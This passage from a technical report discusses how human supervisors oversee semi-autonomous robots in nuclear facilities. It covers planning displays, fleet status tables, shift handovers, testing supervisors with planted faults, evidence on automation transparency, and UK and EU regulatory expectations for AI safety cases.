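When robots build something together, the supervisor has to understand the order of the work as well as each movement. Connect-R is a design for hydraulic robots, each one to two metres long, that join into a frame inside a radioactive space. Other robots can then climb along the frame instead of finding a way through the rubble. Sayed, Roberts and colleagues (2021) explain why this helps in *Modular Robots for Enabling Operations in Unstructured Extreme Environments*. At 530 grays an hour, the highest dose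 rate they give for Fukushima's Unit 2, most of the 23 nuclear robots they compared would fail within two hours. A robot that spends those hours mapping and avoiding obstacles will have little time left for its task. A Connect-R module whose electronics have failed can still serve as part of the frame.

The software that plans the building work represents the space as a grid and records where the modules are, which way they point and what actions they can take. In *Autonomous Building of Structures in Unstructured Environments via AI Planning*, Roberts, Franco and colleagues (2021) gave these actions names that an operator can understand. "Traverse" moves a module one connection point along another module, "place line" extends a row, and "place ceiling" starts the next layer up. The operator can specify the whole structure, or only require that part of it reach a certain point. The planner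 then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves this goal.

The conditions for each action can explain a module's behaviour. For example, a module can traverse only if its neighbour has enough free connection points. If the supervisor asks why a module hasn't moved yet, the answer might be that the module it needs to climb along isn't in place. This answer is more useful than a list of coordinates, and the supervisor can check it on a camera.

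The supervisor can see each step in a visualisation and has to approve it before the robots carry it out. The supervisor can also stop the plan at any time, change the goal and have the software make a new plan from the latest sensor data. Giving actions different penalties can influence the plan, for example by setting a high penalty for putting modules where radiation is high. But the planner doesn't always look for the plan with the lowest total penalty, because that can take too long. The robots may therefore build the left side first, for example, only because that was the first workable order the software found.

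The planner records that a position is occupied, but not which module is there. Ten identical modules can fill ten positions in more than 3.6 million ways, and the planner can treat all of these as one arrangement, which saves a great deal of computing. But the support engineer needs to know which module has the leaking valve or the highest dose, so a separate record has to link each position in the plan to a particular machine.

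The modules also depend on each other for power and support, and one of them has to connect to the power source. If that module fails, every module beyond it may lose power. The supervisor therefore needs to see the power route as well as the shape of the frame.

*vPlanSim* (Roberts, Mastorakis and colleagues) describes a viewer that lets a user step through a plan in 3D by pressing a button. The viewer shows the order of the actions but leaves out physics, so a step could look fine even if the module were too heavy to lift. The paper includes no test with users. Roberts's 2023 thesis, *Task planning and the Connect-R*, calls the planning model "human-intuitive" and lists a software tool for interacting with the system, probably this viewer, among its main contributions. Readable action names are a good start, but a team would still have to test whether supervisors notice a bad step in a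 long plan.

### What a fleet display has to show

A supervisor with four robots can't watch four full sets of camera feeds and force readings at once. The main display should show the fleet and let the supervisor open any robot's own display in one step.

Suppose two more robots join the running example. A cart carries the shielded container, and a survey robot checks the floor ahead of it. The work robot freed the old component at 11:00 and is now holding it, but its left elbow will overheat at 11:30. At 11:10, the supervisor finishes a telephone call and looks back at the screen:

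| Robot | What it is doing | What it is waiting for | Start helping by | Changes since 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey robot | Standing in the doorway, position uncertain | Supervisor | 11:17 | Stopped at 11:06 |
| Work robot | Holding the component | Cart | No help needed yet; load down by 11:30 | Dose rate doubled, left elbow getting hotter |
| Cart | Standing outside with the container | Survey robot to clear the doorway | – | Arrived at 11:08 |
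| Camera robot | Watching the component | Nothing | – | Moved to a new viewpoint at 11:04 |

The survey robot comes first, although it is in no danger. The component has to be in the container by 11:30. Lowering it takes four minutes and the cart needs six minutes to get into position, so the doorway has to be clear by 11:20. Moving the survey robot takes the supervisor three minutes, so they have to start by 11:17. If the display ranked the robots by their own condition, the hot elbow would be at the top and the supervisor might spend those seven minutes on it. As with a single robot, alarms should be ranked by harm and time, but the software also has to follow the chain of waiting tasks. If the supervisor can't meet the deadline, the work robot should put the component on the stand.

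Chains of this kind can also form a loop. The work robot may be waiting for a better camera view while the camera robot waits for the work robot's arm to move out of the way. Each status looks normal on its own, but neither robot will move until someone intervenes. The software should look for loops and report them as faults.

A supervisor may want to know why a robot is waiting. The reason may be which robot got the task, the order of the tasks or the path, so an explanation based on one robot's log may miss it. *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews and a questionnaire on what developers and industry practitioners need explained about the paths of several robots. The study covered warehouses, computer games and mining, so a nuclear team would need to ask its own supervisors similar questions.

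The column of changes should cover the time since the supervisor last looked at that robot, show each old value beside the new one, and list only changes that affect a decision. A replay, like the one in the Glasgow twin, is better for finding out how something happened. But replaying 12 minutes at normal speed takes another 12 minutes, during which the other robots keep working.

The display should also show what the robots share. If three of them use the same radio relay, the supervisor should be able to see that before the relay fails. The map should record which robot supplied each part, so the team can remove one robot's scans if its position estimate turns out to be wrong.

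### Handing over to another supervisor

When a job outlasts a shift, a new supervisor has to take over robots that may be halfway through a task. A handover report such as "All four robots are fine" can be wrong if people pass it on without checking it, as happened at Fukushima with the pipes that were in the wrong order.

Handover takes longer with a fleet because the outgoing supervisor has to keep attending to the robots while explaining them. Suppose explaining four robots takes 12 minutes, at three minutes each. With the averages used above, four robots keep the supervisor busy 69% of the time, so the explanation would take about 39 minutes, with frequent interruptions. It is better to bring the robots to safe states first, or to have a third person supervise them during the briefing. Nobody should hand over a robot that is holding a load unless there is no alternative.

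For each robot, the outgoing supervisor should cover:

- its current task, and what it is waiting for
- anything unusual, such as a camera that cuts out or a joint that runs hot
- temporary changes, including silenced alarms, altered limits and bypassed interlocks
- the next decision and its deadline
- anything the supervisor suspects but hasn't confirmed

Temporary changes are the easiest to miss because a silenced alarm looks the same as one that hasn't been triggered, so the software should list these changes automatically. Suspicions won't appear in any log unless someone writes them down. For example, a supervisor may have noticed that the third bolt felt rougher than the others, even though its torque stayed within the limit.

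The new supervisor should then check the important points on the live displays and restate the next decision for each robot in their own words. The outgoing supervisor should hand over control one robot at a time and stay until the new supervisor has dealt with every robot at least once. The support engineer should change shift at a different time, so that someone in the room remembers the last few hours.

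Handovers also happen mid-shift. When a bolt binds and the supervisor has to drive the work robot by hand, someone else must take over the other robots within minutes, without time for a full briefing. The team should decide before the job who that person is and which robots will stop instead of being handed over. The second supervisor should practise this handover on the mock-up with a load already hanging from the work robot's arms, and should have the fleet display open from the start of the job.

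## Testing whether the information helps

A supervisor can like every display in the running example and still miss a slipping wrench. To find out whether the information helps, the team has to test its own supervisors on faults, with and without the new information, and compare what they notice and do.

### What to measure

Testers usually measure situation awareness by interrupting the task. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers. For the bolted component, these might be "Which bolts are still in?", "What is carrying the weight?" and "Which arm will move next?"

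The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is easier to run because people rate their own awareness, but it can give a different result from SAGAT. One experiment reviewed by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* used both, and extra information about the automation improved only the SAGAT scores. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness. If so, a supervisor who has lost track of the load without realising it would still give a high rating.

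Supervisors who know what is happening may still respond badly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. The team therefore has to measure supervisors' actions as well, preferably in separate runs, because the pauses used to measure awareness disturb reaction times.

| Measure | How to take it | Mistake to avoid |
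|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a planted fault | Seconds from the start of the fault to the supervisor's first stop, question or remark | Averaging only the faults that people noticed |
| Correct takeover | An observer compares the supervisor's actions with a response agreed beforehand | Counting a fast takeover as a success when the load fell |
| Reliance on the robot | Share of sound previews approved and, separately, share of faulty previews rejected | Combining the two into one accuracy figure |
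| Workload | A questionnaire after each step, plus performance on a second task such as answering radio calls | Averaging a quiet hour with one overloaded minute |

The reliance figures need the most care because overall accuracy can rise while the supervisor catches fewer faulty movements. Suppose nine in ten of the movements the robot previews are sound. With the old display, a supervisor approves 85% of the sound ones and rejects 60% of the faulty ones, so 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5% of the decisions are correct. With a new display that adds the robot's reasons, the supervisor approves 95% of the sound movements but rejects only 50% of the faulty ones, so 90.5% of the decisions are correct. Accuracy has risen by eight points, but the supervisor now approves 50% of the faulty movements instead of 40%.

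These invented numbers illustrate a real effect. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) write in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more transparency typically makes people use automation more accurately but can also bias them towards agreeing with it.

The standard workload questionnaire, NASA-TLX, has separate scales, including mental effort, physical effort and time pressure, and the team should look at each one. In one of the reviewed experiments, more transparency raised the workload score, mainly because of the physical scale. The researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort. If that happens with the work robot, shortening its messages may be enough to fix the problem.

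### Why satisfaction and reported trust are not enough

People's opinion of a robot can change without affecting what they do. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* describes an experiment in which a home robot made unusual requests. People who saw it behave erroneously rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely as other participants to do what it asked. Whether the requested action could be undone significantly affected participants' willingness to do it. A trial should therefore include both reversible and irreversible steps, such as moving a camera and releasing a load.

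Trust ratings also may not be a reliable measure of vigilance. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that people's trust in automation may not predict how well they detect its failures. Similarly, *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved people's perception of the collaboration but not their performance.

Scores on even a carefully developed questionnaire depend partly on who fills it in. When Angelopoulos and colleagues varied a robot's behaviour, explanations had the largest effect on its transparency score. People's earlier experience with robots also affected the score, slightly more than the legibility of the robot's behaviour did. Two displays could therefore get different scores just because one group of supervisors had more experience with robots.

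Ratings are still useful because supervisors may switch off a display that irritates them, and their comments can show why they missed something. The team should collect ratings and comments after measuring performance, and shouldn't accept a display because supervisors rated it well.

### Three experiments in a nuclear plant simulator

The closest evidence from the nuclear industry comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). They ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. The crews had to run the plant and respond when something went wrong.

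In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant through devices such as interlocks, controllers and protection systems. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the component it was acting on. There were also dedicated displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

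In the third experiment, an automatic system carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold, while the crew watched and stepped in if it was interrupted. With low transparency, crews had to work out what the system was doing from the plant's temperatures, pressures and other readings. With high transparency, they had two extra displays showing the current part of the sequence, alerts, upcoming actions and a history. The table gives the results reported by van de Merwe and colleagues.

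| | Experiments 1 and 2: automation of components | Experiment 3: automation of whole procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first; better in the second when messages gave the cause of a failure | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Checks of system information | More | Fewer |
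| Reaching the goal of the task | Better | No difference |

The awareness result supports giving causes in fault messages. In the first experiment, the system reported what equipment had failed but not why, and awareness ratings didn't change. In the second, spoken messages gave both the failure and its cause, and the ratings improved. But the crews rated their own awareness, using SART, so they may only have felt better informed.

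The third experiment is more worrying for robot supervisors, because a robot that works through several steps is more like the procedure automation than a valve controller. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't watch the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. A supervisor could likewise miss the component sagging on the camera picture while reading the work robot's list of completed steps.

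However, the third experiment changed the type of automation and also used separate displays for it, so either change could explain the poor result. A robot team can test the effect of separate displays directly. It can show one group the planned path and the robot's reasons on the live camera picture, show another group the same information on a second screen, and plant the same faults for both.

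### Mixed findings elsewhere

Skraaning and Jamieson later looked at the wider evidence with Jeffrey Joe in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), a report for the US government's Idaho National Laboratory. The report concentrates on Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), a model from US military research. Designers who use the model add information in three levels. The first covers the automation's current or proposed actions, the second the reasons for them, and the third the predicted outcomes and how uncertain those predictions are.

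The results didn't follow the levels consistently. Task performance improved as the model predicted only some of the time. Effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to some scales, while effects on trust were sometimes convincing but sometimes appeared in only part of an experiment. Among five of the publications, three reported nothing about situation awareness, one found small improvements and one found no effect. Designers interpreted the levels differently, so two experiments on "level 2" might have tested different information. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to treat the model as validated, and noted that a baseline condition would improve the test.

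Their report also warns that showing operators everything about advanced automation will almost certainly overload them. It cites a 2009 simulator experiment, apparently the third of the three above, as evidence that transparency can distract people from their main tasks. The warning is therefore not independent support for that experiment's result, and the displays it tested are about 17 years old.

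The same report uses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to show the danger of hiding too much. A faulty sensor made an automatic function push the aircraft's nose down, but no display showed the pilots the function and their manual didn't mention it. Electronic stability control in cars, by contrast, works silently and saves many lives. Skraaning and colleagues recommend testing choices about what to hide in realistic conditions with people in control. For the work robot, a filter that smooths out hand tremor could probably stay off the screen, but the supervisor has to know about any function that can move an arm against their command.

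### What the reviews conclude

The systematic review by Van de Merwe and colleagues is the most useful for this purpose because it groups experiments by what people had to do. They searched three databases for work published between 2000 and the start of 2021, and from 1,575 papers, 17 experiments met their criteria.

When people had to accept or reject the automation's proposals, more transparency tended to help them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones without adding to their workload. People who supervised automation and could take over also tended to do better with more transparency, except in the third nuclear experiment. The results were unclear for people who only watched. Most of the experiments were small or used volunteers from outside the field. Twelve of the 17 didn't use experts, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

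Two meta-analyses, which combine results statistically, reached different conclusions about whether automation transparency improves performance. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. They also found that people depended more on the automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and couldn't conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

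Transparency may still help on average despite the second result, since ten studies with different displays and tasks could be too few to show a benefit. Together, the reviews give good reason to expect information to help someone judging a proposal, but they don't justify skipping tests of a particular display.

More recent experiments help to explain the differences. Many of them use a simulated task in which volunteers manage uninhabited vehicles with automated advice:

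- Extra information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it, according to *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025).
- *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency made people with good control of their attention more accurate but didn't help those with poorer control.
- Letting people choose their own level of transparency gave no better accuracy than a fixed level, as Tatasciore and colleagues found.
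- In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display. It didn't improve their accuracy.

The last result is a reason not to rely on reminders to "stay alert". If a supervisor approves faulty previews, changing the preview is more likely to help than adding a reminder.

Researchers also disagree about whether less checking is good. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), transparency didn't make decisions more accurate, but people checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. The paper describes this as a benefit because people worked faster. In the third nuclear experiment, however, less checking was associated with missed deviations. A robot supervisor's job is to check, and a few extra seconds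 before a lift matter very little, so a nuclear team should treat a fall in checking as a possible problem until detection results show otherwise.

### When the robot may be wrong

A robot can make an unwise request because it has only partial information about the scene. *How Humans Comply With a (Potentially) Faulty Robot* (Simon, Guérin and colleagues, 2023) reports an exploratory experiment in an industrial setting, in which a robot made requests of people that could be wrong for this reason.

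The researchers varied two kinds of transparency. In *robot-to-human* transparency, the robot gives information about itself and its task. In *robot-of-human* transparency, it shares the information it has about the person. In the running example, the camera robot might ask the supervisor to raise the work robot's left arm because the arm blocks the view. "I can't see behind the arm" would be the first kind, and "You haven't looked at this picture for four minutes" would be the second.

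Adding the second kind to the first changed how people complied with the robot, how much they trusted the request and how they perceived risk. Task performance and completion time varied with the level of transparency, but mental workload didn't, so a team that measured only workload would have concluded that the two designs were equivalent.

Whether a change in compliance is an improvement depends on whether the robot's requests are sound. The supervisor should refuse if there is a cable behind the arm, but refusing when there isn't one wastes time and dose. The acceptance trial therefore needs both sound and unsound requests that look alike on the screen. The team should also be careful with messages about the supervisor's own behaviour, because supervisors may agree with a robot more than its information justifies if it seems able to detect what they have overlooked.

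### What carries over to robot supervisors

In approved automatic movement, the supervisor approves a preview, which is very similar to accepting or rejecting a proposal. The evidence that transparency helps is strongest for that kind of decision. It is weak for watching, which is most of what the supervisor does in supervised autonomy. A team should therefore expect good information to help more in approved automatic movement, and should test supervised autonomy more heavily.

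An effect's direction is more likely than its size to carry over from plant crews to robot supervisors. In a plant crew, several trained people share the work and often have minutes to respond, while a robot supervisor may be alone and a jammed bolt can overload the arm in less than a second. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* advises care when applying transparency to time-critical decisions.

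Volunteers differ from supervisors in skill and motivation, but the differences don't always favor the supervisors. An expert may spot a strange wrench angle at once, but may also have seen so many good movements that they stop looking. The same paper points out that studies of experts in realistic tasks have generally found benefits, and counts Skraaning and Jamieson's among them. Their first two experiments fit that description, but the paper leaves out the third.

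The methods carry over best, because planted faults, paused tasks and separate scores for sound and faulty proposals work as well with a robot as with a reactor. Since the benefit of the information may depend on a person's attention, the participants should be the people who will supervise the real job, including the least experienced one.

### An acceptance trial for the running example

The team first needs a list of faults that includes more than broken parts. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sorts failures into four groups, which the table applies to the work robot. In this scheme, a failure is *systemic* when the automation itself may be working but receives bad data, hides a fault elsewhere or operates outside the conditions it was designed for. Systemic failures deserve extra trials because the robot may report that everything is normal.

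| Kind of failure | Planted fault | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary: the automation's own output is wrong | The planner puts the gripper 30 mm to the left of the component | Reject the preview |
| Systemic: sound automation receives bad data | Someone moves the component 15 mm after the scan | Stop and ask for a new scan |
| Systemic: automation hides a fault | A worn gripper pad slips, and the software keeps squeezing harder | Notice the rising grip force and put the load on the stand |
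| Breakdown between person and automation | The robot returns to automatic mode after a short loss of the link | Check the mode before touching the joystick |
| Human slip | Someone enters the load as 5 kg too light | Question a contact force of 49 newtons in open space |

The trial begins in simulation, where a dropped load does no damage. Each supervisor uses both the old and the new display, and half start with the old one so that practice doesn't favour either. The faults they meet with each display are similar but not identical, because they might recognise a repeated fault. In simulation, the team can reject bad layouts, try the most dangerous failures, and pause runs to ask SAGAT questions.

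A full-size mock-up includes things the simulator may get wrong, such as glare, bending metal, real delays and the feel of a binding thread. To create a fault, the tester can glue a bolt, replace a live camera picture with a recording or fit a worn socket to the wrench. Someone who knows about the fault needs a separate stop button, and the load should be supported from below.

The mock-up also provides the reaction time for the stopping-distance calculation. Suppose 95% of the supervisors' responses take 2.2 seconds or less, instead of the 1.0 second assumed earlier. At 50 mm/s, the required clearance rises from 87.5 to 147.5 mm. If the real gap is only 87.5 mm, the arm has to slow down to just under 27 mm/s, and a runtime monitor has to cover the one response in 20 that would still be too slow.

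In the facility itself, testers should plant only faults that cannot cause harm. While both arms are still and the load is secure, the tester can freeze a camera image before the supervisor approves the next movement, or show a preview based on an old scan and block the robot from carrying it out. The owner of the safety case should agree to each fault beforehand. This stage is mainly for checking that the facility's lighting, delays and noise match the mock-up's, and it will add few planted faults to the total. The team should also record every real fault and near miss during the first jobs.

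Testers have to tell supervisors that the trial will include faults, but not when, what kind or how many. Most sessions should contain none. If every session has three, supervisors will learn to look for three, and their detection rate will be a poor measure of how well they notice faults in normal work. Testers also have to count unnecessary stops, because a supervisor who stopped the arm every minute would catch nearly every fault.

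### How many faults to plant

Suppose the team wants to claim that supervisors detect at least 95% of faults. If the true rate is exactly 95%, the chance of detecting *n* faults in a row is 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, so that a run without a miss would be unlikely at that rate or any lower one:

*0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4*

The team therefore needs 59 detections without a miss. If the true detection rate were 95%, the chance of having no misses would be 5.1% after 58 trials and 4.8% after 59. Detecting 20 out of 20 would support a claim of only 86%, and a claim of 99% would need 299 detections without a miss.

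If the team allows for one miss, it needs 93 trials, and it has to choose that number before it starts. If it plans 59 trials but extends to 93 after one miss, the chance of accepting an arrangement that detects only 95% of faults rises from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and they rarely are. A small team might have four supervisors who each do about 15 trials. Someone who has caught one frozen picture will look for the next, and someone who never checks the scan's age may miss every fault that depends on it. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. Even with a modest *r* of 0.1, 59 trials count for only 59/2.4, or about 25. Twenty-five detections without a miss support a claim of 89% detection. If each person either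 always or never detects a certain fault, the 59 trials count for only four, and the claim falls to 47%.

The trials also have to represent the faults that will occur in the plant, but the team can introduce only those it has thought of. The number of trials for each fault matters too. If 50 of 59 trials used frozen pictures and nine used slipping wrenches, nine out of nine would support a claim of only 72% for the wrenches. To claim 95% for each of the five faults in the table, the team would need 295 trials. At half an hour each, they would take nearly 150 hours, not counting sessions without faults.

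Few teams can do that, so they should save the large samples for faults that only a person can catch. Where a clutch or monitor already prevents harm, a dozen trials may be enough to find the worst problems with the display. If a supervisor misses a fault and the team changes the display, the count for that fault restarts at zero. The next series needs new versions of the fault, because the control room staff will have heard about the old one.

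## Showing a regulator that the supervision is safe

Trials can show that supervisors catch most planted faults, but a nuclear regulator will also ask what happens when they miss one. The owner of the safety case has to explain how the supervisor, the display and the automatic protection together keep the risk low, and has to update that explanation as the software and the plant change.

### What the law requires

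British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the design to the site operator. It doesn't specify how many cameras a robot needs or how many robots one person may supervise. The operator has to show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and ONR, the British regulator, judges whether the evidence is adequate.

A nuclear site licence has binding conditions, including Licence Condition 22 on modifications to existing plant and experiments on it, and Licence Condition 24 on operating instructions. Environmental permits for radioactive substances contain similar conditions. A robot that keeps learning while it works is hard to reconcile with these conditions, because its behaviour would change without anyone approving the change and would soon stop matching the written instructions. Participants in a 2023 exercise on AI raised this problem, according to ONR and the Environment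 Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, is more specific about supervisors. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning. The function must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that need intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine or to move it to a safe position and state. If the function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

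These rules apply to machines that ensure their own essential safety functions without constant operator involvement. The camera robot in the running example might qualify, but the work robot probably wouldn't, because it waits for approval before each movement.

The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for or used in a nuclear installation, but only if compliance could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. A team relying on this exclusion should therefore be able to say which requirement conflicts with nuclear safety. The ban on operating without supervision could be one, if a robot that loses its link has to carry its load to a stand before it stops. The regulation isn't law in Great Britain, but a British team could still use its wording to check a display.

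Approval in one country doesn't carry over to another. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission state that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others won't necessarily accept it.

### What the regulators advise

That joint paper isn't binding, and according to its disclaimer, it represents neither requirements nor guidance. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments*, which university researchers wrote with ONR in 2021, is also advisory. It supplements existing standards and encourages developers to design autonomous robots to be easier to verify.

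The Canadian, UK and US regulators sort uses of AI on a grid. One axis runs from software that informs a person's decision to software that acts with little or no human involvement. The other axis measures how seriously a failure could affect safety or security. The table places parts of the running example on the grid, assuming each part uses AI.

| | AI informs or advises | AI acts |
|---|---|---|
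| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: software summarises the log after the job | Region 2: camera robot chooses viewpoints in open space |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: work robot plans a lift, and the supervisor checks the preview | Region 4: a learned controller adjusts the grip while the load is hanging |

In region 3, somebody can check the AI's output before it takes effect. In region 4 there may not be time, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to deal with its failure. A preview therefore keeps the lift in region 3 only if the supervisor can find the mistakes in the preview. If the preview and the digital twin share a position error, the supervisor's approval adds very little protection against it.

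A use can also look less dangerous than it is. The regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which puts extra demands on the reactor's protection systems. In the running example, the camera robot belongs in region 2 only while it is away from the vessel opening. If it stops in the opening, it traps the work robot inside.

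The paper defines AI as technology that can learn from data or experience. If the work robot plans its paths with conventional software, the usual software standards apply. If it uses AI, the regulators suggest starting from the existing standards, listing what they don't cover and explaining how to manage those gaps. The regulators don't expect AI standards specific to the nuclear industry in the near future.

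The chapter on human factors is useful for any semi-autonomous robot. It lists six questions to settle between the person and the system. The answers below are suggestions for the work robot.

| Matter to settle | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What the person has to know | The supervisor can do the job by hand on the mock-up and knows which surfaces the depth camera can't measure |
| How the person monitors the system | Live pictures and measured positions, with no other duties while the arm is near the wall |
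| How the system monitors itself | It compares its position with the approved path and stops if the difference is too large |
| How anyone recognises that a person has to step in | An alarm from the runtime monitor, or the supervisor's own suspicion |
| How control passes to the person | The robot holds the load still, and the screen shows "manual" only when the robot's controller confirms it |
| When and how control goes back | After a new scan, preview and approval, and never automatically when a lost link returns |

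Designers can easily overlook the last of these. After the supervisor has driven the arm by hand, the robot's old plan starts from the wrong position and may include removing a bolt that is already out.

The regulators also warn about complacency. This matters for the safety case because a supervisor who caught every fault in a two-hour trial may be less alert after fifty uneventful jobs.

The team should also make it easy for a supervisor to stop the robot on a suspicion. In the 2023 exercise, participants discussing AI for inspections thought operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. Stopping the robot should not require such a justification, because a supervisor who expects to defend every stop will wait for more evidence, and there is no time for that near the vessel wall.

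### The March 2026 reports

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, finished two reports for ONR in March 2026. ONR has published them, but they are Adelard's research and recommendations, not rules.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) divides AI systems into those that provide information, give advice, have limited control or act with full autonomy. Approved automatic movement counts as advice because a person has to accept each action. Supervised autonomy could count as limited control only if the limits are tight. A robot that plans long sequences involving several machines would count as fully autonomous, even with someone watching.

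Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the risk as low for information and advice, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. These ratings are relative, and advice can still be very risky if it misleads someone about a critical decision.

Unlike the regulators' grid, the route map considers whether anyone would notice a failure. A failure with a minor effect on safety functions is rated low risk if conventional monitors can detect it and medium risk if they can't. For a failure with a significant effect, the ratings are medium and high. A switch can easily detect a gripper that opens at the wrong time. A plausible but wrong diagnosis of a jammed bolt is much harder to detect, and Adelard warns against assuming that an operator will intervene in such cases.

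Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance methods on systems with at most limited control before attempting full autonomy. It judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases, in which researchers identify the gaps. In the second phase, regulators would accept the first AI components for uses that need only low reliability. Critical systems would come in the third, which Adelard expects to take three to ten years. A team that wants a learned controller to carry a heavy component next year is unlikely to find an established route to approval.

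### What to claim when the AI may fail

The 2023 exercise was a *regulatory sandbox*, in which regulators and companies explore how an innovation might win approval without the regulator making a decision. ONR and the Environment Agency ran it with nuclear operators, researchers and Adelard. They examined two hypothetical uses of AI, one to help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects and the other to control a robotic glovebox. The findings aren't formal regulatory positions, but they give a good idea of the questions a team will face.

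Participants didn't think it was possible to quantify the reliability of an AI component, and they noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had failed. They advised assigning a probability of 1 to any AI failure that could have serious consequences. A year later, the three regulators agreed that no method existed for calculating the failure probability of an AI component. They also thought that testing alone could not provide significant assurance that an AI system is safe.

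The safety case therefore has to concentrate on the system around the AI. Adelard offers three claims that a team could make:

- The system can tolerate the failure. The camera robot may choose a useless viewpoint, but at low speed in open space it does no harm.
- Something else prevents the harm. The work robot may plan a path into the wall, but a runtime monitor stops it first.
- The AI removes a greater risk than it introduces.

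The third claim is the easiest to misuse. The regulators suggest that the risk of an AI system damaging a glovebox may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares workers. But a person driving a robot from another room avoids the same dose, as with the Atomic Weapons Establishment's arm, so the team should compare the AI with teleoperation, not with a person's hands in the gloves. The AI might still be the better choice if operators are scarce or make more mistakes when tired, but the team would need evidence of that.

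The first claim isn't enough by itself either. Adelard points out that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would be safe too. To show that the risks are ALARP, the team also has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative.

### A safety case for the running example

The main claim is that the team can replace the bolted component while keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). To support this, the team argues that for each serious hazard, something other than the path planner prevents the harm or makes it tolerable. These hazards include the arm hitting the wall, the load falling, a robot getting stuck, and people entering while the load is insecure. The table shows what the team might claim for each kind of protection.

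| Protection | Claim | Argument | Evidence | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Detects at least 95% of a stated list of faults and stops the robot in time | The supervisor has no other duties, and each fault leaves enough time to respond | Acceptance trials, training records | Faults that develop faster, and faults missing from the list |
| Display | Marks any picture or reading that is more than one second old | Every value carries the time of its measurement | Tests in which engineers freeze each source in turn | Whether the supervisor notices the mark |
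| Runtime monitor | Stops the arm before it reaches the wall, at speeds up to 50 mm/s | It has its own distance sensor and needs only 7.5 mm to stop the arm | Braking tests with the heaviest load, checks of its software | Excessive force once the tool is touching something |
| Interlock | Keeps the gripper closed under load, whatever the software commands | A mechanical latch holds it, even without power | Inspection, load tests, power cuts | A bad grip at the start, or use of the manual release |

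The last column is as important as the first. If the supervisor's claim covers only slow faults and the monitor's covers only movement in free space, neither claim covers a jammed bolt. The team needs the slipping clutch to protect the bolt, and the clutch needs its own claim and evidence.

The claims also differ in strength, because an engineer can list the ways a latch might fail, but nobody can do the same for a supervisor or a neural network. The regulators recommend using the simplest possible technology alongside AI, so that an unknown failure can't cause harm. The owner of the safety case should therefore rely on the latch, the clutch and the monitor where possible, and on the supervisor only for what those three can't do.

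### Why shared parts weaken the argument

Suppose that when the arm heads for the wall, the supervisor fails to stop it one time in 20 and the monitor fails one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both will fail with a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one time in 20,000.

Now suppose that both rely on the same distance sensor, and that it gives a wrong reading one time in 500. If a wrong reading defeats both, the probability becomes:

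*shared failure + (1 − shared failure) × supervisor × monitor = 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00205*

That is about once in 490 times, or 41 times as often as before. Making the monitor's software ten times as reliable would hardly help, because the sensor causes nearly all of the failures.

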